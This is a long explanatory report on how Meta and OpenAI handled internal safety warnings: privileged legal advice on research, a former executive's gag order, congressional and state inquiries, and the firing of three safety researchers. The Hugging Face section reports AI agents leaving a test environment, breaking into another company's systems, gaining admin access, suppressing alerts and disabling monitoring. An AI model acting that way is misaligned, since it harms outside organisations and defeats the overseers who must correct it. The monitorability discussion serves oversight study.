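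Williams applied the crime-fraud exception after finding probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud or misconduct. She rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege in 2021, when an executive publicly denied that the company suppressed unwelcome research. A company can therefore deny suppressing research and still withhold legal advice that might contradict the denial, unless an exception applies.

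Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. She said the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

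Two California courts ruled the other way that month. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the federal decision, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both. The federal judge considered sworn statements from employees, which Williams had declined to do, and found no showing that Meta had destroyed the underlying documents. The versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state judge held that privilege covers advice about what to research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

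The Chamber argues that lawyers routinely review drafts, for example to stop one employee's speculation from reading like the company's conclusion. If legal advice lost its privilege whenever it made a case harder to prove, companies could hardly ask for it. This is a good defence of correcting careless wording, but it is less persuasive when a lawyer tells a researcher to remove an accurate finding because investigators might read it.

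In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's ruling. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), the court held that the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error". That is a demanding test, so the appeal judges did not necessarily agree with her. In Williams's court, Meta did not challenge the accuracy of the messages. The courts disagree about whether this kind of advice is misconduct.

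### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the arbitration order

Meta has also used a contract to restrict what a former executive could say. Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, published a memoir about the company, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta began arbitration, a private alternative to court, under the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. Within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging or critical comments about Meta. The order was provisional and did not decide whether the book was true, and her publisher kept selling it.

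On 9 April 2025, Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. She alleged that Facebook had developed censorship tools for the Chinese government, briefed Chinese officials on technologies including AI, and helped advertisers target teenagers who felt worthless. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

The order probably could not have stopped her from testifying. Read literally, a ban on critical comments includes comments to senators. But Meta would have needed a court to enforce it, and American courts are reluctant to enforce private agreements that keep truthful evidence from the government. No court is known to have ruled on this question in her case. The order still made it risky for her to repeat her testimony outside the hearing, for example to a reporter.

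Hawley said that Meta was threatening Wynn-Williams with damages of $50,000 for each breach. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British MP, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy. Meta said that Wynn-Williams had agreed to the terms voluntarily, that the $50,000 applied to each material breach, and that she had not yet had to pay anything.

### The incentive not to write findings down

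A company may prefer not to write down findings that could become evidence against it. Zuckerberg raised a similar thought in 2021, after The Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. In an email to two senior executives, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". 9to5Mac interpreted this as a suggestion that Meta do less research. According to *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the company discussed centralising, outsourcing or disbanding some of the work, and favoured centralising it. The email emerged in early 2026 as evidence in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, according to AppleInsider.

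Sattizahn testified that lawyers told him dozens of times that certain data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harms. The four documents in the D.C. case support his account of the motive, since some of the advice mentioned investigators and lawsuits.

At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out another example from The Washington Post's report. After parents gave unwelcome answers in a survey, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher that he could not destroy those answers but could reduce such answers in future. She also suggested wording questions so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". Meta said she was keeping the study to its approved purpose, which did not include younger children. Even if that is true, the effect of her advice was to preserve the existing evidence but collect less from then on.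 Under the California state court's reasoning, advice like this would normally stay privileged.

Meta may also have kept fewer records of who had seen a finding. Before 2021, Sattizahn contributed slides to safety reviews with Zuckerberg. He testified that managers afterwards stopped telling researchers directly whether Zuckerberg had seen their work, and that the managers said they did this to avoid leaving a trail.

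But Meta kept doing research. Its staff continued to run surveys that produced damaging results well after Haugen's disclosures, and Sattizahn told senators that the company needed some studies to show it was complying with privacy rules. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Meta avoided recording particular findings a regulator could use.

Not recording a finding doesn't always protect a company, because evidence of it may exist elsewhere. Senator Marsha Blackburn quoted an employee's internal post from 2017: "We have a child problem." Existing research can also be used against a company. In March 2026, jurors in the New Mexico case watched a recorded deposition in which lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about findings by Meta's researchers. He played down many of them, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*.

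Other AI developers may not behave as Meta allegedly did. Sattizahn called the practice "pure Meta" when asked whether it was common in the industry. He had worked at Sony and alongside people from Google, and had not heard of such deference to lawyers anywhere else. Still, any developer can avoid an awkward finding by not running the test, unless a law or a binding commitment requires it. Whistleblower protection does little about this, because employees then have no result to disclose.

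Outside researchers could produce some of the missing results. Senator Chris Coons told the hearing he was developing a bill to support independent research on AI platforms, alongside an existing proposal for social media. Savage advised him that these researchers would need to see the data before anyone at the company had analysed it.

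## The Hugging Face breach and what Congress was told

Meta's former researchers said lawyers kept findings out of the written record. Two OpenAI employees, by contrast, emailed a safety warning to top executives. Months later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, House Democrats asked OpenAI whether anyone had warned it of such an incident. The New York Times made the emails public at the end of September.

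### The breach and the missed signs

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Both companies concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The California Attorney General's Office said in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The office added that, by OpenAI's account, the company did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing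 models or applications.

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarised the signs that the company had missed. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On-call staff traced a 27 June alert from a security tool to agents using the message board, and let the test continue. In a letter to Sam Altman, Representative Greg Casar (2026) described a third occasion, on 5 July, when OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity and the tests again continued. The attack on Hugging Face began about a week later.

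OpenAI conceded in the report that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have "triggered an earlier response". Hindsight explains only part of this, because in June the tool worked and staff correctly identified the cause, so the mistake was deciding to carry on. That decision is easier to understand if the people on call did not know what the other team had seen in May, since the alert would have looked like a single oddity. But in that case, the company had failed to pass a warning from one team to another.

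Sabin reported that on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Two days later, the company told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The two employees' emails

On 29 September The New York Times (republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new safeguards.

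Times reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees sent a warning and that executives replied. The claim that OpenAI then changed nothing is based on what the employees said, and they spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to talk. The article does not include the date of the emails or the names of the executives who replied. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that is little reason to doubt messages its reporters had read.

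Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI kept improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and had slowed some of its AI development. In the remarks the Times printed, he did not dispute the emails or say what executives had done about them.

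Two employees said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months about monitoring and weaknesses in some of the software the company relied on. They said OpenAI dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly. Some outsiders described a similar response. Researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri said the company had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported.

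In the emails, as the Times described them, the employees were worried about monitoring and did not predict that agents would attack another company. Better monitoring might have let staff stop the agents sooner, but it would not have made the test environment any harder to leave. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). A replay is easier than live monitoring because the engineers already know what kind of behaviour to look for. Even so, OpenAI's own result supports the employees' view that monitoring was worth more attention.

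OpenAI also put more engineers on security after the breach. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI probably had too few people on security before then if it needed to move so many, but Brockman did not say how many had worked on monitoring tests.

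### The letters of 10 August

On 10 August Casar and other House Democrats sent three letters. In one, MeriTalk reported, 19 members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule the hearings. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's questions about the request.

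The other two letters went to the companies. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published the one to OpenAI, which 29 members signed. They asked OpenAI to release the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. Several of the questions concerned what people at OpenAI had known:

- Question 6: whether "internal or external actors" had warned OpenAI that it was "at risk of such an incident", what the company had done about it, and why that had not been enough.
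- Question 8: how OpenAI had monitored the agents, whether it ran some tests on a separate system without monitoring, and what lay behind a Reuters report about monitoring that had been disconnected in earlier tests.
- Question 10: when OpenAI first learned that its models could get out of isolated test environments.
- Question 13: how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public.
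- Question 21: when OpenAI's rules required staff to report such an incident to the company's leaders and to outsiders, and whether staff had followed them.

A complete answer to question 8 would have given Congress many of the facts behind the employees' complaint, even if OpenAI had never mentioned the emails. An answer to question 6 could show whether executives knew about the weakness and accepted it, which technical records cannot show.

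Senators had asked OpenAI a similar question in 2024. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, they asked whether employees had "raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity practices".

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, but did not provide the logs. According to Casar's follow-up letter of 2 September, the company referred the members to a conference presentation, its own blog post, technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and assessments by two outside evaluators. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its engineers were building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, but dates the reply 2 September.

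Casar called the reply "insufficient" and listed nine points OpenAI had not answered. It had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, although it acknowledged in a footnote that there had been "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". It had not confirmed or denied the reports about disconnected monitoring. It had not said how it classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, or whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach. He asked for full answers to all 23 questions by 15 September.

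The members wanted OpenAI to release the logs publicly, and it could have had a good reason not to. Records of a successful cyberattack may contain methods that others could copy, as well as another company's data. Those risks would not have prevented OpenAI from showing the logs privately to congressional staff, and they don't explain why it gave no count of earlier incidents.

Casar's list did not include the question about warnings, but the list was not exhaustive, and he still wanted every question answered. On 2 September, four weeks before the Times article, he had no public evidence that anyone had warned OpenAI. Investigators can easily overlook a missing answer when they don't know that the document it would have mentioned exists.

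### Other inquiries

The Casar letters were among several overlapping inquiries. Some of the others came from people with more power to insist on an answer.

- 31 July. The Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) announced the request on 3 August. They wanted to know how the models had got round safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner.

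- Late August. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of the company's technical report, according to Sabin. Attorneys general in other states asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents.

- Early September. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Altman for records on the agents' activity after further reporting by the Times. Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* added that he was worried about reported steps by OpenAI to limit independent accountability.

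- 10 September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the breach and "other incidents of AI models going rogue", as reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess the safety of OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesman, Nate Evans, answered that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

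- 30 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena. On the same day, an official of the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have been its original cause.

- 29 October. Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 further sets of questions, due on 13 November. They raised the employees' warnings, which were by then public, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

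Hawley's investigation could have the most force of those in Congress. He began with a letter, but he belongs to the majority party and leads a Senate subcommittee, so he has a better chance than Casar of following it with a subpoena.

### Was the August reply incomplete or false?

According to Constantin, the House Democrats wrote in their October letter that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. If so, OpenAI left question 6 at least partly unanswered. The lawmakers did not accuse OpenAI of falsely denying that it had received any warning.

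A reply can also mislead without containing a false statement. OpenAI referred the members of Congress to its August report, in which it admitted to missing several early signals. A reader could easily have taken these signals, which came from a security tool and from staff who were watching the agents, as the full list. The Times wrote that nobody had previously reported the employees' exchanges with executives. Someone who relied on the report would have learned that staff misjudged an alert in June, but not that executives had heard complaints about monitoring and put the release date first.

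One innocent explanation for the omission is that the people who drafted the reply did not know about the emails. Policy staff and lawyers usually write such letters, and only a few executives may have seen the emails. Employees told the Times that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security and that Altman, to whom the members had written, was not closely involved. But the drafters could not have answered question 6 properly without asking the people in charge of security. If those people had received the emails, the breach should have reminded them.

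OpenAI may also have read the question narrowly, so that an employee's complaint about weak monitoring would not count as a warning that agents would attack another company. That reading of "such an incident" is defensible but strained, because the members asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI that it was *at risk*. Weak monitoring increases the risk that agents will do damage before anyone stops them.

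Another possibility is that OpenAI didn't work through the questions one by one. It mostly sent the members to documents that were already public, and Casar found nine other gaps. This suggests that OpenAI was more likely trying to say as little as possible in general than to hide two particular emails. Its lawyers also had reason to be careful, because Alabama had sent its subpoena about a week earlier and anything the company told Casar was likely to become public. Legal caution is a common and lawful reason for silence, but it would mean that OpenAI knew what it was leaving out.

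None of these explanations requires intent to deceive, and the public evidence is not enough to show which is right. To find out, an investigator would need to know who drafted the reply, whether they asked the executives about warnings, and whether anyone removed an answer from a draft.

After 29 September, OpenAI could no longer plausibly say it was unaware of the emails. The October letter gave it a chance to explain them, but the 13 November deadline passed with no public sign of an answer.

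### The duty of candour in a voluntary reply

A company that answers an information request can commit a crime by lying, but only in some circumstances.

The main federal statute on false statements, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies even to people who are not under oath. It punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a false statement on a matter within the government's jurisdiction, if the statement is material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision. In Congress, it covers only administrative paperwork and investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office. Casar and his colleagues wrote as individual members rather than for a committee, so even a lie to them would probably have fallen outside the statute, although a prosecutor might dispute what counts as an "office".

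Omissions are even harder to punish. The same statute prohibits concealing a material fact, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) the federal appeals court in Washington held that the prohibition applies only to people with a legal duty to disclose the fact. The court rejected the argument that someone who starts answering an official's questions must tell everything. OpenAI had no evident legal duty to tell House Democrats about its employees' emails.

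If OpenAI had written "nobody warned us" to Hawley's subcommittee, and the person who signed the letter had read the emails, that could have been a crime. If the company had written three pages about its new monitors and not answered the question, it would probably have broken no law. The risk would still have been greater than with Casar, because a separate obstruction statute covers committee inquiries and can apply to someone who withholds information for an improper purpose. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, which is difficult when a company can point to lawyers who advised it to be brief.

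The members used the practical remedies they had, which were to publish their questions, criticise the reply and ask again. Their question about warnings became much more useful after the employees took the considerable risk of going to the press, because the members could then ask OpenAI about a specific event, and it was harder for the company to give a general answer.

### What California's investigators learned

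On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. No court has ruled on his claims yet.

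According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests. It had publicly disclosed 27. Casar had asked for a similar count in August (question 13) but had not received one.

The comparison is not exact, because Casar asked about a single year and about any action outside a model's authorised boundary, which is a broader category than losing control of an agent in a test. OpenAI also could not have given the later total in August, because it found some cases of unauthorised internet access only when it reviewed old records afterwards. But it could have given Casar the number it knew then, with a warning that the number might rise.

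Bonta's office was still dissatisfied with what OpenAI gave it. According to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with a little information that was already public, "self-serving blog posts", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. If this is accurate, Bonta's investigators fared much like Casar, who received references to public documents, though Bonta, unlike Casar, can ask a judge to enforce his demands.

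OpenAI disputes the allegations. Pusateri said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the detailed technical report and the independent reports that OpenAI had published. Much of what outsiders know about the missed signs comes from these disclosures, but OpenAI chose their scope.

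Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI was giving that assurance while the two employees were telling executives that monitoring was inadequate, their emails would be evidence in this case that the company knew the assurance was wrong. OpenAI could reply that two employees' opinion does not prove that the monitoring was inadequate.

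Some of what Casar had asked about came out by other means. The Associated Press reported that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In August the members had asked whether models had ever evaded monitoring in this way, and about the reports of disconnected monitoring. The disclosure is relevant to both questions but may not concern the same cases.

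### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI, that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

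House Democrats wrote to Altman and Amodei on the same day and asked both for logs. They also asked Amodei how Anthropic's models had escaped and what protections the company had introduced since the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 22 signatures on the letter to Anthropic, while MeriTalk counted 23.

Rep. Greg Casar was no more satisfied with Anthropic's reply. He told the company that it had failed to release its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He considered the most important omission to be how often Anthropic's models had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year, and whether the company had told anyone. OpenAI had left the same question unanswered. Because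 the two companies are rivals and had different incidents, this makes it less likely that OpenAI's reticence in August was specifically about the employees' emails.

No report has emerged that Anthropic executives rejected a written warning about monitoring before these incidents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. In ABC News' account, he did not claim to have warned anyone about a particular test.

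The later inquiries concentrated on OpenAI. Hawley addressed his letter to Altman, although he said he was also interested in other incidents, and Bonta sued only OpenAI. Pusateri objected that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. Google and Meta had reported similar incidents, but according to the Times, OpenAI's models were involved in more known incidents than any other company's, including those that experts found most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, told the newspaper that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very bad security, but that its competitors were not much better.

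## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say the company's reasons were a pretext. Days earlier, The New York Times had reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives about weak monitoring. The newspaper did not name the employees, and no public information connects the emails to the three researchers.

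### The dispute over monitorability

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. People can also read the steps. If an agent writes that it plans to use a stolen password, a monitoring program can flag the plan before the agent acts. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called this a "happy coincidence" in The Wall Street Journal's account of the dismissals, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

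Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to preserve this advantage. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. All three researchers joined or rejoined OpenAI around that time, so the company knew their views when it hired them.

Developers could lose the advantage by changing how models are built. An ordinary model can do only limited computation between one word and the next, so it has to write down intermediate results on a hard problem. A different design could let the model carry its reasoning forward as internal numbers, which researchers call "neuralese" and which people cannot read. Such a model might be more capable, so a company might want to build it even though its own staff would understand less of what it was doing. A company that refused might fall behind a rival that went ahead,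 so the researchers wanted an agreement across the industry.

In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal that companies should not make this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

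The three were also outspoken in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, collected some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

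### Korbak's work with METR

OpenAI's leaders had meanwhile agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to the Journal, people inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt, who had publicly called for an investigation, as a contractor to help read the agents' logs.

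Greenblatt was now discussing model designs with Balesni and examining logs of the breach with Korbak. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It matters which conversation OpenAI objected to, because permission to discuss the logs would not obviously include permission to discuss how OpenAI's newest model worked.

METR's report, published in late August, showed how large the attack had been. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later, told the Journal that the report had shocked him. OpenAI had invited METR in and chosen Korbak for the job, which counts against the possibility that it resented the people who helped METR produce such a damaging account.

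### The leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused" on X, but worried about starting an industry race towards models that people cannot monitor. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about reports that changes had made Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception" and that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

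OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to look for The Information's source, since a rival could copy an unpublished design. The story was also embarrassing, because it suggested that the company had made its best model harder to supervise.

Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. In September its security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which deletes each message after a chosen time.

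California generally forbids employers to ask for access to a worker's personal messages, unless the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception. It is unclear from public accounts whether the researchers could have refused access without losing their jobs.

Greenblatt told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. METR has since hired him, which suggests it believes him. OpenAI has not publicly identified The Information's source.

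About a week after checking the phones, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him at his meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

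The Journal broke the news on 1 October. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that OpenAI had accused three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A company spokesperson said the researchers had broken policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI did not name them, according to Common Dreams, but one of the Journal's reporters soon did.

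### The letter and OpenAI's statement

The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October. They recommended that OpenAI keep its models monitorable, continue to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders, and fulfil its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. They also asked for clear rules on working with external organisations. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

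Their individual posts were more accusatory. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company had punished all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

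OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported. In the memo, which OpenAI said it had shared with staff the day before the researchers went public, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the statement of 9 October. In it, OpenAI's research leaders made these points:

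- A thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information.
- The investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".
- The dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.
- OpenAI would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.
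- It was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.
- It agreed that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

The research leaders also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas and said they were "deeply sad" about the outcome. They said they generally kept employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything.

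OpenAI therefore endorsed everything the researchers had recommended but stood by its decision to fire them. Wang was sceptical, writing, "Let's see how that pans out," as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

### The stated reasons and the researchers' answers

Most public information about the reasons OpenAI gave in the dismissal meetings comes from the researchers. The company has since commented on some of those reasons.

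| Stated reason | The researchers' answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak communicated with a third party, METR, through unsanctioned channels. | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI did not tell him what he had said or done wrong. | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. |
| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations. | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once. |
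| Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages on Signal. | Korbak calls this a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason. |
| Wang repeatedly accessed an executive's email. | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. | The company did not have a problem with the access itself. |

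Korbak's answer is only partly convincing. His job required him to talk to METR, but it did not necessarily allow him to use any app he liked or discuss any subject. But if OpenAI objected only to the app, it could have told him to stop using it. It would be more serious if he had discussed something outside the scope of METR's inquiry. He denies sharing confidential information, and OpenAI has not said publicly what he supposedly disclosed.

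Balesni's defence depends on what OpenAI authorised. He says the company let him speak to Greenblatt about the proposal. It might still have objected to his sending a written version, or considered some detail in it secret, though he thought he had removed everything sensitive. A proposal to ban certain model designs could reveal which designs a company was considering. Balesni could strengthen his case by publishing the authorisation, if he has it in writing, as could OpenAI by identifying the detail it considered secret.

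Wang says she once needed access to the executive's inbox for her work and asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. In September 2026 she opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive. She says she did this by mistake and did not share the contents with anyone. OpenAI has said it had no problem with "the access itself", which seems to contradict the reason she says it gave for dismissing her. The company may have meant that it accepted her access but objected to how she used it, for example if she had read many emails, though it has not said so.

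Neither side has published documents on the central facts. OpenAI has not released its investigation, the policies it says the researchers broke, or any example of the information they allegedly mishandled. The researchers have not released Balesni's authorisation, Wang's requests to remove her access, or their messages with Greenblatt. They might face legal trouble if they released company records. Disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers told Greenblatt, unless someone kept a copy.

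### Signs of a pretext

Courts often consider timing, written reasons, equal treatment and shifting explanations when deciding whether an employer's stated reason was a pretext, and all four are relevant to these dismissals.

The timing is suspicious but ambiguous. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers within about two months of Balesni's proposal and about five weeks after METR's report. But Korbak had been raising concerns about monitorability for months, and OpenAI had let him do so publicly. The dismissals followed the phone checks much more closely, which fits the company's explanation that it acted on what its investigators had found.

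The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. An at-will employer usually doesn't have to provide one, and lawyers often advise companies to say little. But without a written reason, the company can more easily change its explanation later, and the employee has nothing specific to rebut. OpenAI's wish for privacy explains why it would not publish the details, but not why it would withhold them from the researchers. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the researchers directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

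A company can use a real breach of its rules as an excuse to get rid of a critic, so the best test would be whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way. If others messaged outsiders on Signal and kept their jobs, the researchers would have a strong argument. Korbak's remark about best practice suggests that many people in the industry use disappearing messages, but it does not show how many at OpenAI used them to discuss company work with an evaluator. Investigators also questioned other staff, and OpenAI has not said what they found or whether it punished anyone else.

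OpenAI's treatment of other employees is some evidence in its favour. Hundreds of its staff signed the petition to slow AI development, and Balesni wrote his proposal with colleagues, but OpenAI is not known to have dismissed anyone simply for taking part in either. If it wanted to punish dissent, it punished only a few dissenters, although dismissing three prominent ones could be enough to warn the rest.

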